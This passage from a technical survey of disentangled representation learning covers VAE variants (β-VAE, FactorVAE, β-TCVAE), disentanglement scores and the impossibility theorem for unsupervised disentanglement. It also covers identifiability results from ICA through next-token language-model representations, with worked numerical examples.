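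A more convincing experiment tested whether the labels could create differences that don't exist. Inecik and colleagues split cells with the same genetic change into two groups and labelled the groups differently. The training loss pushes differently labelled cells apart, but the two groups still overlapped in the reserved part. In this experiment the encoder's only input was gene activity, which gave it no way to separate the groups.

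### Deciding what counts as bias

Researchers have to decide which metadata to treat as bias, and the right choice depends on their research question. TarDis-2, which also moved sex, age and organ out of the unreserved part, preserved cell types better than TarDis-1. Organ is a nuisance variable for a researcher comparing cell types across the whole body, but not for one studying how organs develop. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable phenotype decoding from multicondition sequencing data with ALPINE*, warn that methods for merging datasets can treat real differences between people as batch effects and remove them.

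The best argument for confining bias rather than deleting it is that a researcher can put the reserved part back without retraining the network if it turns out to contain something useful. *Untangling biological complexity*, a commentary on a similar model called CellUntangler, gives an example from ovarian cancer. Separating the response to interferon, an immune signal, from cell type showed that the response occurred in more types of cell than earlier studies had recognised, a finding that would have been hidden if the response had been deleted as noise.

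But confining the bias is hard for the same reason as deleting it, because in both cases the remaining features have to be free of it. Showing this takes the same tests, such as training a new classifier to detect the bias in those features. The full representation also still contains the bias, so if the goal is to keep people from recovering a sensitive attribute, developers have to remove the reserved part before sharing the features.

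Both approaches also work poorly when a biological factor and a technical one always occur together, just as regression could not separate age from illness when every ill person was old. Suppose a DNA pattern raises the score by 2 in heart tissue compared with liver, and by 1 in laboratory A compared with laboratory B. If A studies only hearts and B only livers, the data contain only the combined difference of 3.

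An independence penalty can't solve this, and it may even favour a wrong answer. In the correct solution, both halves represent the same pattern, because it has a biological effect of 2 and a technical effect of 1. The penalty discourages this because it makes the halves depend on each other, and instead favours putting the whole difference of 3 in either half. The penalty discourages the correct solution even when both laboratories study both tissues. Confining bias in this way assumes that biological and technical effects involve different patterns in the DNA, which may be one reason why the strongest penalty damaged both halves.

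The single-cell models have similar problems. Piran and colleagues say that when properties are correlated, the desired result is unclear and predictions for unseen combinations may be unreliable. Inecik and colleagues found that TarDis could confuse age with donor unless the data included several donors of varying ages. They recommend reserving parts for only a few properties, chosen according to the research question, because if every available property has its own part, correlated properties get mixed up and leak into the unreserved part.

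## Learning independent factors without labels

Biolord and TarDis can only isolate a property that somebody has recorded. Unsupervised methods search for the factors of variation using the data alone, usually assuming that the factors vary independently. If colour and viewing angle are independent in a set of photographs, a network with independent latent variables might encode colour in one variable and angle in another.

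Most of these methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which is also the basis of TarDis.

### The VAE objective

The encoder of a VAE turns an image x into a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point. For each latent variable j, it outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The code is zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. Training maximises

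E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, rewards accurate reconstruction. For a decoder with Gaussian errors, it amounts to the negative squared error. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the cloud for this image, q(z|x), is from a fixed prior p(z). Under this prior, the latents are independent and each has a standard normal distribution.

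For one latent, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and if that holds for every image, the latent is pure noise. To pass on any information, the encoder has to move the mean or reduce the noise, and both increase the divergence. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, for example, the divergence is about 2.25 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, point out that the divergence, averaged over the data, is an upper limit on how much information the latents can carry about an image.

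### β-VAE and blurred images

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the second term by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The stronger pull towards an independent prior was expected to make the latents independent too. On CelebA, the model found latents for skin colour and image saturation without labels. Another latent ran from elderly men to younger women, so it still mixed age with gender.

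A larger β also makes images blurrier, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the networks are linear and each factor is Gaussian, has its own latent and adds variance s² to the pixels, measured in units of the decoder's noise. The reconstruction error is then s²σ², and the average divergence is −ln σ. The two are best balanced when σ² = β/s², which leaves an error of β for each encoded factor. If s² is smaller than β, the loss is lower when the factor isn't encoded.

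| Factor | Pixel variance s² | Error at β = 1 | Error at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| Size | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Tilt | 2 | 1 | 2 (not encoded) |

At β = 4, the decoder gets less exact information about position and size, so it averages over the possibilities and draws soft edges. It also draws every shape at the same average tilt.

Burgess and colleagues observed a similar order on dSprites, a set of 737,280 black-and-white images of hearts, ovals and squares that vary in position, size and rotation. They gave a simplified model the true factors and raised its information capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, it encoded only position, since a shape drawn a few pixels off gets most of its edge pixels wrong. It began to encode size at about 6 nats. The reconstructions showed the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right rotation at 23.8.

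This suggested a way to get sharper images. Burgess and colleagues penalize the divergence's distance from a target C, with the term γ|KL − C|, instead of multiplying the divergence by β. They raise C slowly during training, which lets the model add one factor after another.

They also used the experiment to explain why a latent should line up with a factor. The encoder should give more capacity to factors that matter more for reconstruction. Noise is independent across latents, so the encoder can only assign different capacities by using different latents. This can't be the whole explanation, because horizontal and vertical position always received equal capacity in the experiment, so two diagonal directions would have worked just as well. Higgins and colleagues found that latents very often line up with horizontal and vertical position anyway, but note that nothing guarantees it.

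### Splitting the divergence into three parts

Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the average divergence is the sum of three parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

To derive this, we write the ratio q(z|x)/p(z) as the product of q(z|x)/q(z), q(z)/Πⱼ q(zⱼ) and Πⱼ q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ), then average the logarithm of each.

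The first part is the mutual information between image and code, which is necessary for good reconstruction. The second is the total correlation, which is zero only if all the latents are independent. The third measures how far each latent's own distribution is from a standard normal.

β-VAE penalizes all three parts equally. In the example with position, size and tilt, the latents are already independent and standard normal over the dataset, so the second and third parts are zero. Increasing β then only removes information, which blurs the images without separating anything further.

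The obvious remedy is to put extra weight on the total correlation alone. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, did this in a method called FactorVAE, which maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ · KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ))

β-TCVAE, the method that Chen, Li and colleagues developed independently, has an equivalent objective. It multiplies the total correlation by β and leaves the other two parts at their ordinary weight of 1. The ordinary divergence already contains the total correlation once, so FactorVAE's γ corresponds to β − 1.

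A small example shows what total correlation measures. Suppose two latents are each 0 or 1, and the combinations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Each latent is 1 half the time, so every combination would have probability 0.25 if they were independent. The total correlation is

2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats

With only two latents, this is the same as their mutual information. If the latents were always equal, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

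### Shuffled codes and a discriminator

For a real VAE, total correlation is hard to compute because q(z) is an average over every image in the dataset. FactorVAE estimates total correlation with a second network, the discriminator.

At each step, the encoder turns a batch of images into codes. The algorithm takes a second batch of codes and shuffles each latent separately across the images. For example, if the second batch is (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0), shuffling the second latent might give (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0). Each latent keeps the same set of values, but the two latents no longer vary together, so the shuffled codes behave like samples from the product of the latents' separate distributions.

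The discriminator learns to output D(z), the probability that a code is real and not shuffled. Kim and Mnih then estimate

total correlation ≈ E[ln(D(z) / (1 − D(z)))]

where the average is over real codes. In the example with two binary latents, the best possible discriminator gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.25) ≈ 0.62 for codes whose entries match and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.29 for the others. The logarithms are 0.47 and −0.92. Matching codes make up 80% of the real ones, so the average is again about 0.19.

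The VAE trains to reduce this estimate, weighted by γ, while the discriminator trains to tell the two kinds of code apart. Rakowski and colleagues used the same comparison in their random forest test for DNA features, but only after training. Kim and Mnih found that training was stable with ten latents and batches of 64. The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training, and fell further with a higher γ.

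β-TCVAE does without the discriminator. For a code z that came from image i, it estimates q(z) from the M images in the batch:

q(z) ≈ (1/(NM)) Σⱼ q(z|xⱼ)

where N is the size of the dataset. A plain average over a random batch would usually leave out image i, which contributes most to the density at z. Here the batch always contains image i, and the extra division by N corrects for that. The estimate of the logarithm is biased, but it needs no second network and no further settings.

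DIP-VAE, another VAE from the same period, is closer to the whitening penalties discussed earlier. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), it penalizes the difference between the latents' covariance matrix and the identity, so it also misses nonlinear dependence.

### What low total correlation can't show

A VAE can reach zero total correlation by ignoring its input. If the encoder gives every image the same distribution over codes, equal to the prior, the latents are independent but carry no information about the image. Kim and Mnih therefore compare models only at similar reconstruction error. A later impossibility theorem showed that even informative, independent latents need not match the true factors.

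As with the correlated labels in CelebA, forcing independence penalizes the correct latents when the factors are correlated. If two binary factors had the probabilities in the example above, latents that matched them exactly would have a total correlation of 0.19 nats. With γ = 40, Kim and Mnih's best setting on dSprites, the penalty would be 7.7 nats per image. This is large, given that 7.3 nats was enough to encode both position and size in the experiment by Burgess and colleagues.

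Chen, Li and colleagues tested correlated factors on computer-generated faces that varied only in two pose angles, making some combinations of angles up to four times as likely as others. β-TCVAE could still separate the two angles. It did so more often than β-VAE or InfoGAN, but less often than when poses were sampled evenly. On CelebA, it found 15 recognizable attributes, though some, such as mustaches and glasses, shared a latent.

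### Scores for disentanglement

Researchers mostly test these methods on synthetic datasets with known factors, and use the labels only after training. They can't judge the methods by reconstruction error, because entangled codes often give the sharpest images.

Higgins and colleagues proposed the first widely used score for disentanglement. They generate pairs of images that share one factor, such as size, while the other factors vary. They average the absolute differences between the two images' codes over many pairs, and a linear classifier uses the result to identify the shared factor. The score is the classifier's accuracy. On dSprites, β-VAE scored 99.23%, principal component analysis 84.9% and an ordinary VAE 61.58%.

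The 99.23% score is weaker evidence of disentanglement than it looks. Kim and Mnih showed that this score can be perfect even when one factor is missing from the code, because the classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination. One of their β-VAE models scored 100% with latents for horizontal position, vertical position and size, but none for rotation. They left shape out of this test.

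Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, also holds one factor fixed. It divides each latent by its standard deviation over the whole dataset and finds the latent that then varies least. After many repetitions, it assigns each latent to the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. The score is the share of cases in which this assignment matches the fixed factor.

Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures whether a single latent captures each factor. For each factor, MIG takes the mutual information between the factor and its most informative latent, subtracts the mutual information for the second most informative latent, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors.

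DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The first part measures whether each latent serves a single factor. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) computes it by training boosted decision trees to predict each factor from the latents and recording how important each latent is. If pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's importance that belongs to factor j, and M is the number of factors, then

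Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_M pᵢⱼ

Dᵢ is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The final score averages Dᵢ over the latents, weighted by their total importance. Completeness measures whether each factor depends on a single latent, and informativeness measures how well the latents predict the factors.

Here is an invented model with four latents and three factors. Each entry is the information a latent contains about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy.

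| Latent | Size | Angle | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| z₄ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gaps are 0.8 for size, 0.6 for angle and 0 for hue, because two latents encode hue equally well, so the MIG is 0.47. If we treat the same numbers as importances, D is 1 for every latent except z₂, where it is 0.49 because a quarter of its importance is for hue. The weighted average of D is 0.84. The FactorVAE score would probably be near 1, since fixing the hue reduces the variance of z₃ and z₄ most, and the voting can assign both to hue.

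*From Core to Detail* (2026) tested flows, which are invertible networks, on Shapes3D, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes with six factors. The flows spread each hue evenly over two latents, and all of them had a lower MIG than three of the VAEs. Yet one flow had the highest DCI score, 0.52 compared with 0.42 for β-TCVAE. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the score, and this problem also affects comparisons among VAEs.

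### FactorVAE against β-VAE

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites with ten random seeds per setting. At a reconstruction error of about 45, the best average score on the FactorVAE metric was 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE. FactorVAE also scored much higher than an ordinary VAE while hardly increasing the reconstruction error, as the three-part split predicts.

The best single models scored 0.889 and 0.814. Both captured position and size but did not separate rotation from shape well. These were the last two factors to appear in the capacity experiment. Shape also takes one of three discrete values, which a Gaussian latent represents poorly.

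On Shapes3D, both methods scored 1.00 in their best runs, and FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error, at 3,515 against 3,570. Many other runs failed to separate shape from size, and results varied greatly with the random starting point of training.

Chen, Li and colleagues found the same instability. On dSprites and a set of synthetic faces, β-TCVAE generally had the highest or near-highest median MIG, but about half of its runs could still do poorly. FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites when they built it from fully connected layers, whereas Kim and Mnih had used convolutions. The advantage of penalizing only total correlation seems real, but it is not much use to someone who can train only one model and has no labels to check it with.

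### InfoGAN, Deep InfoMax and FineGAN

In their survey, Wang and colleagues classify methods by the type of model, the structure of the representation, the amount of supervision and whether the factors are assumed to be independent. The VAEs above are unsupervised, assume independence and use one number per factor, which they call a dimension-wise structure. Other methods give each factor a whole vector, or arrange the factors in a hierarchy. Some allow causal links between factors, as in pictures of a pendulum whose shadow depends on both the light and the pendulum's angle.

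InfoGAN, from 2016, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator G makes images from random numbers, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. InfoGAN divides the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, and rewards mutual information between c and the image. This is hard to compute directly, so a third network, q, learns to recover the code from the image. The method maximises

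E[log q(c|x)] + H(c) ≤ I(c; G(z, c))

where H(c), the entropy of the code, is fixed. If the generator ignored c, the third network could not recover it.

The entries of c are independent from the start because the researchers draw them at random. Size and colour could still each depend on the same two entries, because the third network could recover both entries just as well. InfoGAN also requires choosing the number and type of entries in the code.

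Kim and Mnih tested a more stable version of InfoGAN on dSprites. They gave it four continuous entries, one for each continuous factor, and a three-way entry for shape. The best run learned only size, and its three-way entry picked up some position information instead of shape. They had not tuned the architecture extensively, but a bigger one gave similar results. A variant called InfoGAN-CR adds a direct incentive to separate the entries. It generates several images with one entry fixed and trains a classifier to identify the fixed entry, so each entry has to have a recognizable effect.

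Deep InfoMax, which Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains an encoder without a generator or decoder to maximize mutual information between an image and its representation. A scoring network learns to tell whether image features and a representation come from the same image, and the encoder learns to make this distinction easier. One version compares the representation with each image patch separately, which favours information that many patches share.

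This objective doesn't separate factors, so Deep InfoMax adds prior matching. Another discriminator learns to distinguish the representations from samples of a chosen prior with independent entries, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. A VAE pulls each image's distribution over representations towards the prior, whereas prior matching constrains only the distribution over the whole dataset, so it acts on the second and third parts of the divergence but not the first. LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty has the same aim but uses a statistical test instead of a discriminator. The main evidence for Deep InfoMax was classification accuracy on its representations, which doesn't show that single units match factors.

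FineGAN, by Singh, Ojha and Lee (2019), uses a hierarchical generator that draws an image in three stages. For a bird, the first stage paints the background, the second adds the bird's outline, and the third fills in its colours and texture. Each stage has its own code, and the last two use InfoGAN's reward to make their codes recoverable. Several appearance codes share each shape code, on the reasoning that many species have similar bodies but different plumage. After training, a user can combine the shape of one bird with the colours of another.

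Much of the separation in FineGAN comes from its architecture, since a code that enters only at the background stage can't directly change a bird's plumage. FineGAN is not fully unsupervised, because it needs boxes around the objects to learn what a background looks like. During training, it keeps correlated factors together. Ducks usually appear on water, for example, so each appearance code is paired with a fixed background code. Users can choose the two codes independently only after training.

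### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. To learn a disentangled representation, researchers add an encoder that compresses an image into several codes, often vectors, which the denoising network receives as an extra input. Flow matching is a related technique that learns to move continuously from noise to an image.

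Compression causes less blur with diffusion decoders. A VAE's decoder averages over whatever the code leaves out, which blurs the image, while a diffusion model can fill in sharp details, although they may not match the original.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports much higher scores than older methods on MPI3D-toy, a set of simple rendered images of a robot arm. Flow matching had a FactorVAE score of 0.931 and a DCI disentanglement score of 0.710, compared with 0.410 and 0.300 for the strongest VAE and 0.523 and 0.318 for the strongest GAN. Its improvement in DCI over other diffusion methods was smaller, and some of them matched its FactorVAE score. Most of the progress therefore seems to come from using diffusion models rather than from training them with flow matching.

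The training method also matters. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) used the same encoder and decoder as DisDiff, an earlier diffusion method, and clearly outperformed it on Shapes3D and MPI3D. Its FactorVAE score was 8% higher than the second-best method's on these datasets, and its DCI score was 15.7% to 21.4% higher. The paper attributes the method's advantage over VAEs partly to its use of vectors. A vector can represent a hue or a shape that a single number can't, so comparisons with VAEs that have ten single-number latents are not quite like for like.

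Cars3D remains a difficult dataset. It has 17,568 images of 183 cars, each shown from 4 elevations and 24 angles (*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching*, 2026). *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) added a penalty that favours sparse dependencies, which raised the FactorVAE score on Cars3D from 0.708 to 0.752 but the DCI score only from 0.135 to 0.144. With the same penalty, a diffusion model called EncDiff isolated the cars' colour. Cars3D labels each car's identity but not its colour, so a model that separates colour from body shape would score lower on the MIG, which penalises splitting one labelled factor between two latents.

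In all three benchmarks, every combination of factors occurs equally often, as the independence penalties assume. On CelebA, where attributes are correlated, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* also reports the best average score for matching latents to labelled attributes, and the most realistic images. This comparison is more relevant to ordinary photographs, but it can cover only the 40 labelled attributes.

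## Why independence alone does not identify the factors

Suppose images vary in two independent factors, size s and hue h, each with a standard normal distribution. An encoder could output s and h themselves, or it could output

a = (s + h)/√2 and b = (s − h)/√2

which is the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both a and b have variance one, and their covariance is ½(Var s − Var h) = 0. They are also jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent. Each of them mixes size and hue equally, but the total correlation is zero for either pair, so no independence penalty can prefer the true one. Reconstruction does not help, because a decoder can rotate a and b back before it draws the image.

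In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use this rotation to show that a VAE with the usual Gaussian prior is not identifiable. A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine the true factors, up to harmless changes such as their order.

The problem also arises with non-Gaussian factors, because an encoder can mix them nonlinearly. An independence penalty can rule out some linear mixing, however. If size and hue are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the pairs (s, h) fill a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The diamond's coordinates, a and b, are dependent, since b has to be near the middle of its range when a is near either end. The penalty would therefore be lower for the square than for the diamond.

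### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough for any distribution of this kind. Let z contain two or more independent factors with density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every factor. (Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for all i and j.)

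The proof constructs f by a detour through Gaussians. It replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then with the value that has the same percentile in a standard normal distribution. If T stands for these two steps, T(z) is a set of independent standard normals. An orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries mixes them all without changing their distribution, and reversing T restores the original distributions:

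f(z) = T⁻¹(A · T(z))

Suppose again that size and hue are uniform, and that A is the mixing that produced a and b. An image with size 0.9 and hue 0.5 becomes (1.28, 0) after T, (0.91, 0.91) after mixing and (0.82, 0.82) at the end. An image with size 0.5 and the same hue ends at (0.5, 0.5). Changing only the size therefore changes both latents. Over all the images, the new latents still fill the square evenly, as size and hue did.

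A method given only images can't determine whether they came from size and hue or from the mixed factors and a different generator. A representation that is disentangled for one of these explanations is entangled for the other. Hyvärinen and Pajunen found the same problem in 1999, in work on separating mixed signals. Locatello and colleagues mainly added an explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. Their proof covers only independent factors, but they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

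The theorem covers arbitrary generators, so it doesn't rule out success on a particular dataset. But it does mean success requires further assumptions, called inductive biases. Some must make training favour particular solutions, and others must make those solutions match the factors behind the data.

### The 12,000-model study

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six kinds of VAE, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The methods included β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. All used the same network architecture and ten latents. Four of the datasets were dSprites and variants of it with colour, noise or a painted background. Repeating the experiments would take about two and a half years on one GPU.

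No method was consistently the best, although the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a good run with a bad setting beat a bad run with a good setting. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and settings matter more than the method. This is true of the two combined, but penalty strength added only 22 percentage points, less than the method explained by itself.

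Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise. But researchers usually use the encoder's means as the representation, and the total correlation of the means generally rose, except with the version of DIP-VAE that directly penalizes covariances between the means. Sampled codes can be nearly uncorrelated even when the means are strongly correlated. For example, suppose two means each have variance 0.01 and their correlation is 0.9. If the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.99 to each, the sampled codes have a correlation of only 0.009.

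Most of the disentanglement scores ranked models similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but they agreed less on the other datasets. The exception was modularity, which measures whether each latent has information about only one factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI disentanglement agreed particularly well overall, but they can disagree sharply about individual models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, compares two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled in the images they generate. A FactorVAE had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while a DIP-VAE had 0.33 and 0.94.

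MIG penalizes splitting a factor between latents, while DCI disentanglement penalizes a latent that encodes several factors. The two scores also estimate the links between latents and factors differently. When the researchers computed both scores from the same estimates, the scores agreed less than before. Changing the estimates could also change the ranking of the models.

Someone without labels would also need a way to recognize a good run. None of reconstruction error, divergence from the prior, the training objective or estimated total correlation reliably identified the good models. Locatello and colleagues also tried reusing settings that had scored well elsewhere, although results still depend on the random seed even with good settings. They compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Settings chosen on the same dataset with the same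 score did at least as well as random ones in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% for settings from another dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was different as well. In the longer version of the paper, which added a dataset of robot-arm pictures, the last figure was 52.7%.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids the problem by assuming that the observations are a linear mixture of independent sources, x = Dz. It looks for a matrix M that makes the entries of Mx independent. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) restates Comon's 1994 theorem that if D is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, then Mx equals the true sources up to order, scale and sign. The linear assumption rules out the nonlinear maps used in the impossibility proof, and rotating non-Gaussian sources makes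 them dependent, as it did with the square.

ICA can whiten the data and then rotate the axes until the values along them are as far from Gaussian as possible, because mixing independent sources usually makes them more Gaussian. One way to measure the distance from a Gaussian is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with mean zero and variance one. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian, 1.8 for a uniform source and 2.4 for an equal mixture of two uniform sources, so minimizing it recovers the original axes when the sources are uniform. ICA thus chooses the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined, while concept whitening needs labels to choose it. However, ICA can't do this if training has made the representation Gaussian, which is the aim of both the VAE's prior and LeJEPA's penalty.

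*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) addresses nonlinear mixtures by using an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of each observation x. The distribution of the sources changes with u, but the sources are independent at every value of u. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u is random.

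For example, suppose a recording has two equally long segments with Gaussian sources. The variances of the two sources are 1 and 4 in the first segment, and 4 and 1 in the second. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives latents with a covariance of −1.5 in the first segment and 1.5 in the second. These covariances cancel in the pooled data, but a method that is given the segment boundaries can reject the rotation.

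Khemakhem and colleagues built this idea into a VAE, called iVAE, by making the prior depend on u:

p(z|u) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ|u)

They prove that the data then determine the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. The model might learn the logarithm of size instead of size, for example, but it can't mix size with hue. The proof requires that different sources always produce different observations (apart from noise) and that u changes the sources' distributions in enough ways. For n sources with k varying parameters each, u must take at least nk + 1 values, so five sources whose means and variances both vary would require 11.

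If the sources are Gaussian and only their means vary with u, the data still determine the sources only up to a linear mixture. In the recording example, if both variances were always 1, each segment would be a round cloud with a different centre, so the rotated latents would be independent in every segment.

In a simulation with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, iVAE's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover them. Only iVAE received the segment labels, so the comparison mainly shows that the labels help. The theory assumes unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't establish how many samples practitioners need. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their result also held for discrete observations, but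 withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

Another option is to assume sparse mechanisms, where each factor affects only a small part of the data. Suppose size controls one pixel and hue controls another. The rotated latents a and b would each affect both pixels, so requiring each pixel to respond to at most one latent would exclude them, even if the factors were Gaussian or correlated. Leemann and colleagues call this property disjoint mechanisms. They prove that it determines the factors up to order and scale if an encoder already represents them linearly and ignores other changes in the image.

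This rule suits a bird whose wings, legs and head vary separately, but not a square that varies in position and size, since both change the pixels at its edges. Leemann and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, which only requires the factors' effects on the image to be perpendicular. But the effects of a and b are perpendicular in the two-pixel example too, so this criterion rules out the rotation only if the factors also differ in other ways.

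Sparsity can also describe changes between experimental conditions, and *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this idea to cells. A drug that changes only one factor changes one latent in the right encoding but both latents in a rotated one, so the right encoding is the one in which the fewest latents change. With enough drugs that act on different factors, this can leave only the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each undetermined. Factors that always change together stay mixed.

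Quantized latents, which record only the interval each factor falls in, can be recovered without assuming independence. Suppose the density of the data jumps wherever size crosses 0.5 or hue crosses 0.3. A smooth invertible encoding can bend the lines where these jumps occur, but it can't remove the jumps. The lines are parallel to the axes when the latents are size and hue, but diagonal when they are a and b. An encoding that keeps the lines parallel to the axes can recover each factor's interval, up to the order of the factors and the direction of each scale, but not the exact value within the interval. The function from the impossibility proof doesn't meet the smoothness condition, because it has kinks at the jumps. This approach works only if the data has such jumps and they can be found in high-dimensional images.

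### Representations learned by next-token prediction

For language models, researchers have mostly studied a weaker property, whether two training runs produce the same representation. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call this statistical identifiability in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the true factors. Two runs can produce the same representation even if it mixes those factors.

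A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) y after a text x with probability

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σᵧ′ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′))

where f(x) is the last layer's representation and g(y) is a vector for each token. Replacing f with Bf and g with (Bᵀ)⁻¹g, for any invertible matrix B, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that, if the tokens are varied enough, this is the only freedom. Two models with identical predictions therefore have last-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. Such a map doesn't preserve angles, so two concept directions can be perpendicular in one model and nearly parallel in the other.

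The guarantee requires identical predictions, which real models never make. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models' predictions can be very close in Kullback–Leibler divergence while their representations are very different.

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If two networks have the same outputs, their representations at an inner layer match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

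ε = c√(2L + L²) · Δ

Here c and Δ are constants, and the rest of the network locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The error is zero if distances don't change, but the square root is already 0.46 when L is 0.1. ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation if the representation isn't Gaussian.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of separately trained networks, measuring the average mismatch as a fraction of the representation's diameter. For two copies of Pythia-160M, the mismatch was 0.219 when they could only reorder the units and flip their signs. The best rigid alignment reduced it to 0.150 and the best linear map to 0.131, while ICA, which didn't use matched examples, reduced it only to 0.202. For one pair of masked autoencoders (networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of images), the mismatch was 0.197 with reordering and sign flips, 0.109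 with the best rigid alignment, 0.036 with the best linear map and 0.145 with ICA. They describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but it was clearly worse than that of these image models.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to connect the representation to concepts such as tense or sentiment. They assume that discrete concepts z₁, z₂, … generate both the text and the next token, and that these concepts may depend on each other in any way. Under three conditions, they derive

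f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁|x); log p(z₂|x); …] + b

so the representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts' values. The first condition is that the tokens are varied enough, as in Roeder's theorem. The second is that the text almost completely determines the concepts. The third is that the probabilities of the concepts differ very little from one next token to another, and this difference has to vanish as the text becomes fully informative. The third condition is hard to accept for a concept like tense, because "were" and "is" are strong evidence for different tenses.

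Even if all three conditions hold, the mixture doesn't determine the individual concepts, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues add a sparsity assumption, that only a few concepts are active in any text. They impose it on the probabilities rather than the log-probabilities, because a log-probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present. Under further assumptions, results from sparse coding show that the concepts can be recovered uniquely, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and imperfect training often violate these assumptions.

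### Do architecture and data supply the missing assumptions?

A common reply to the impossibility theorem is that real images don't come from arbitrary generators. Networks learn some functions more easily than others, and physical factors such as position may be easier to encode than the complicated mixtures in the proof. These biases, along with the VAE's independent noise, probably explain why latents often line up with position on dSprites.

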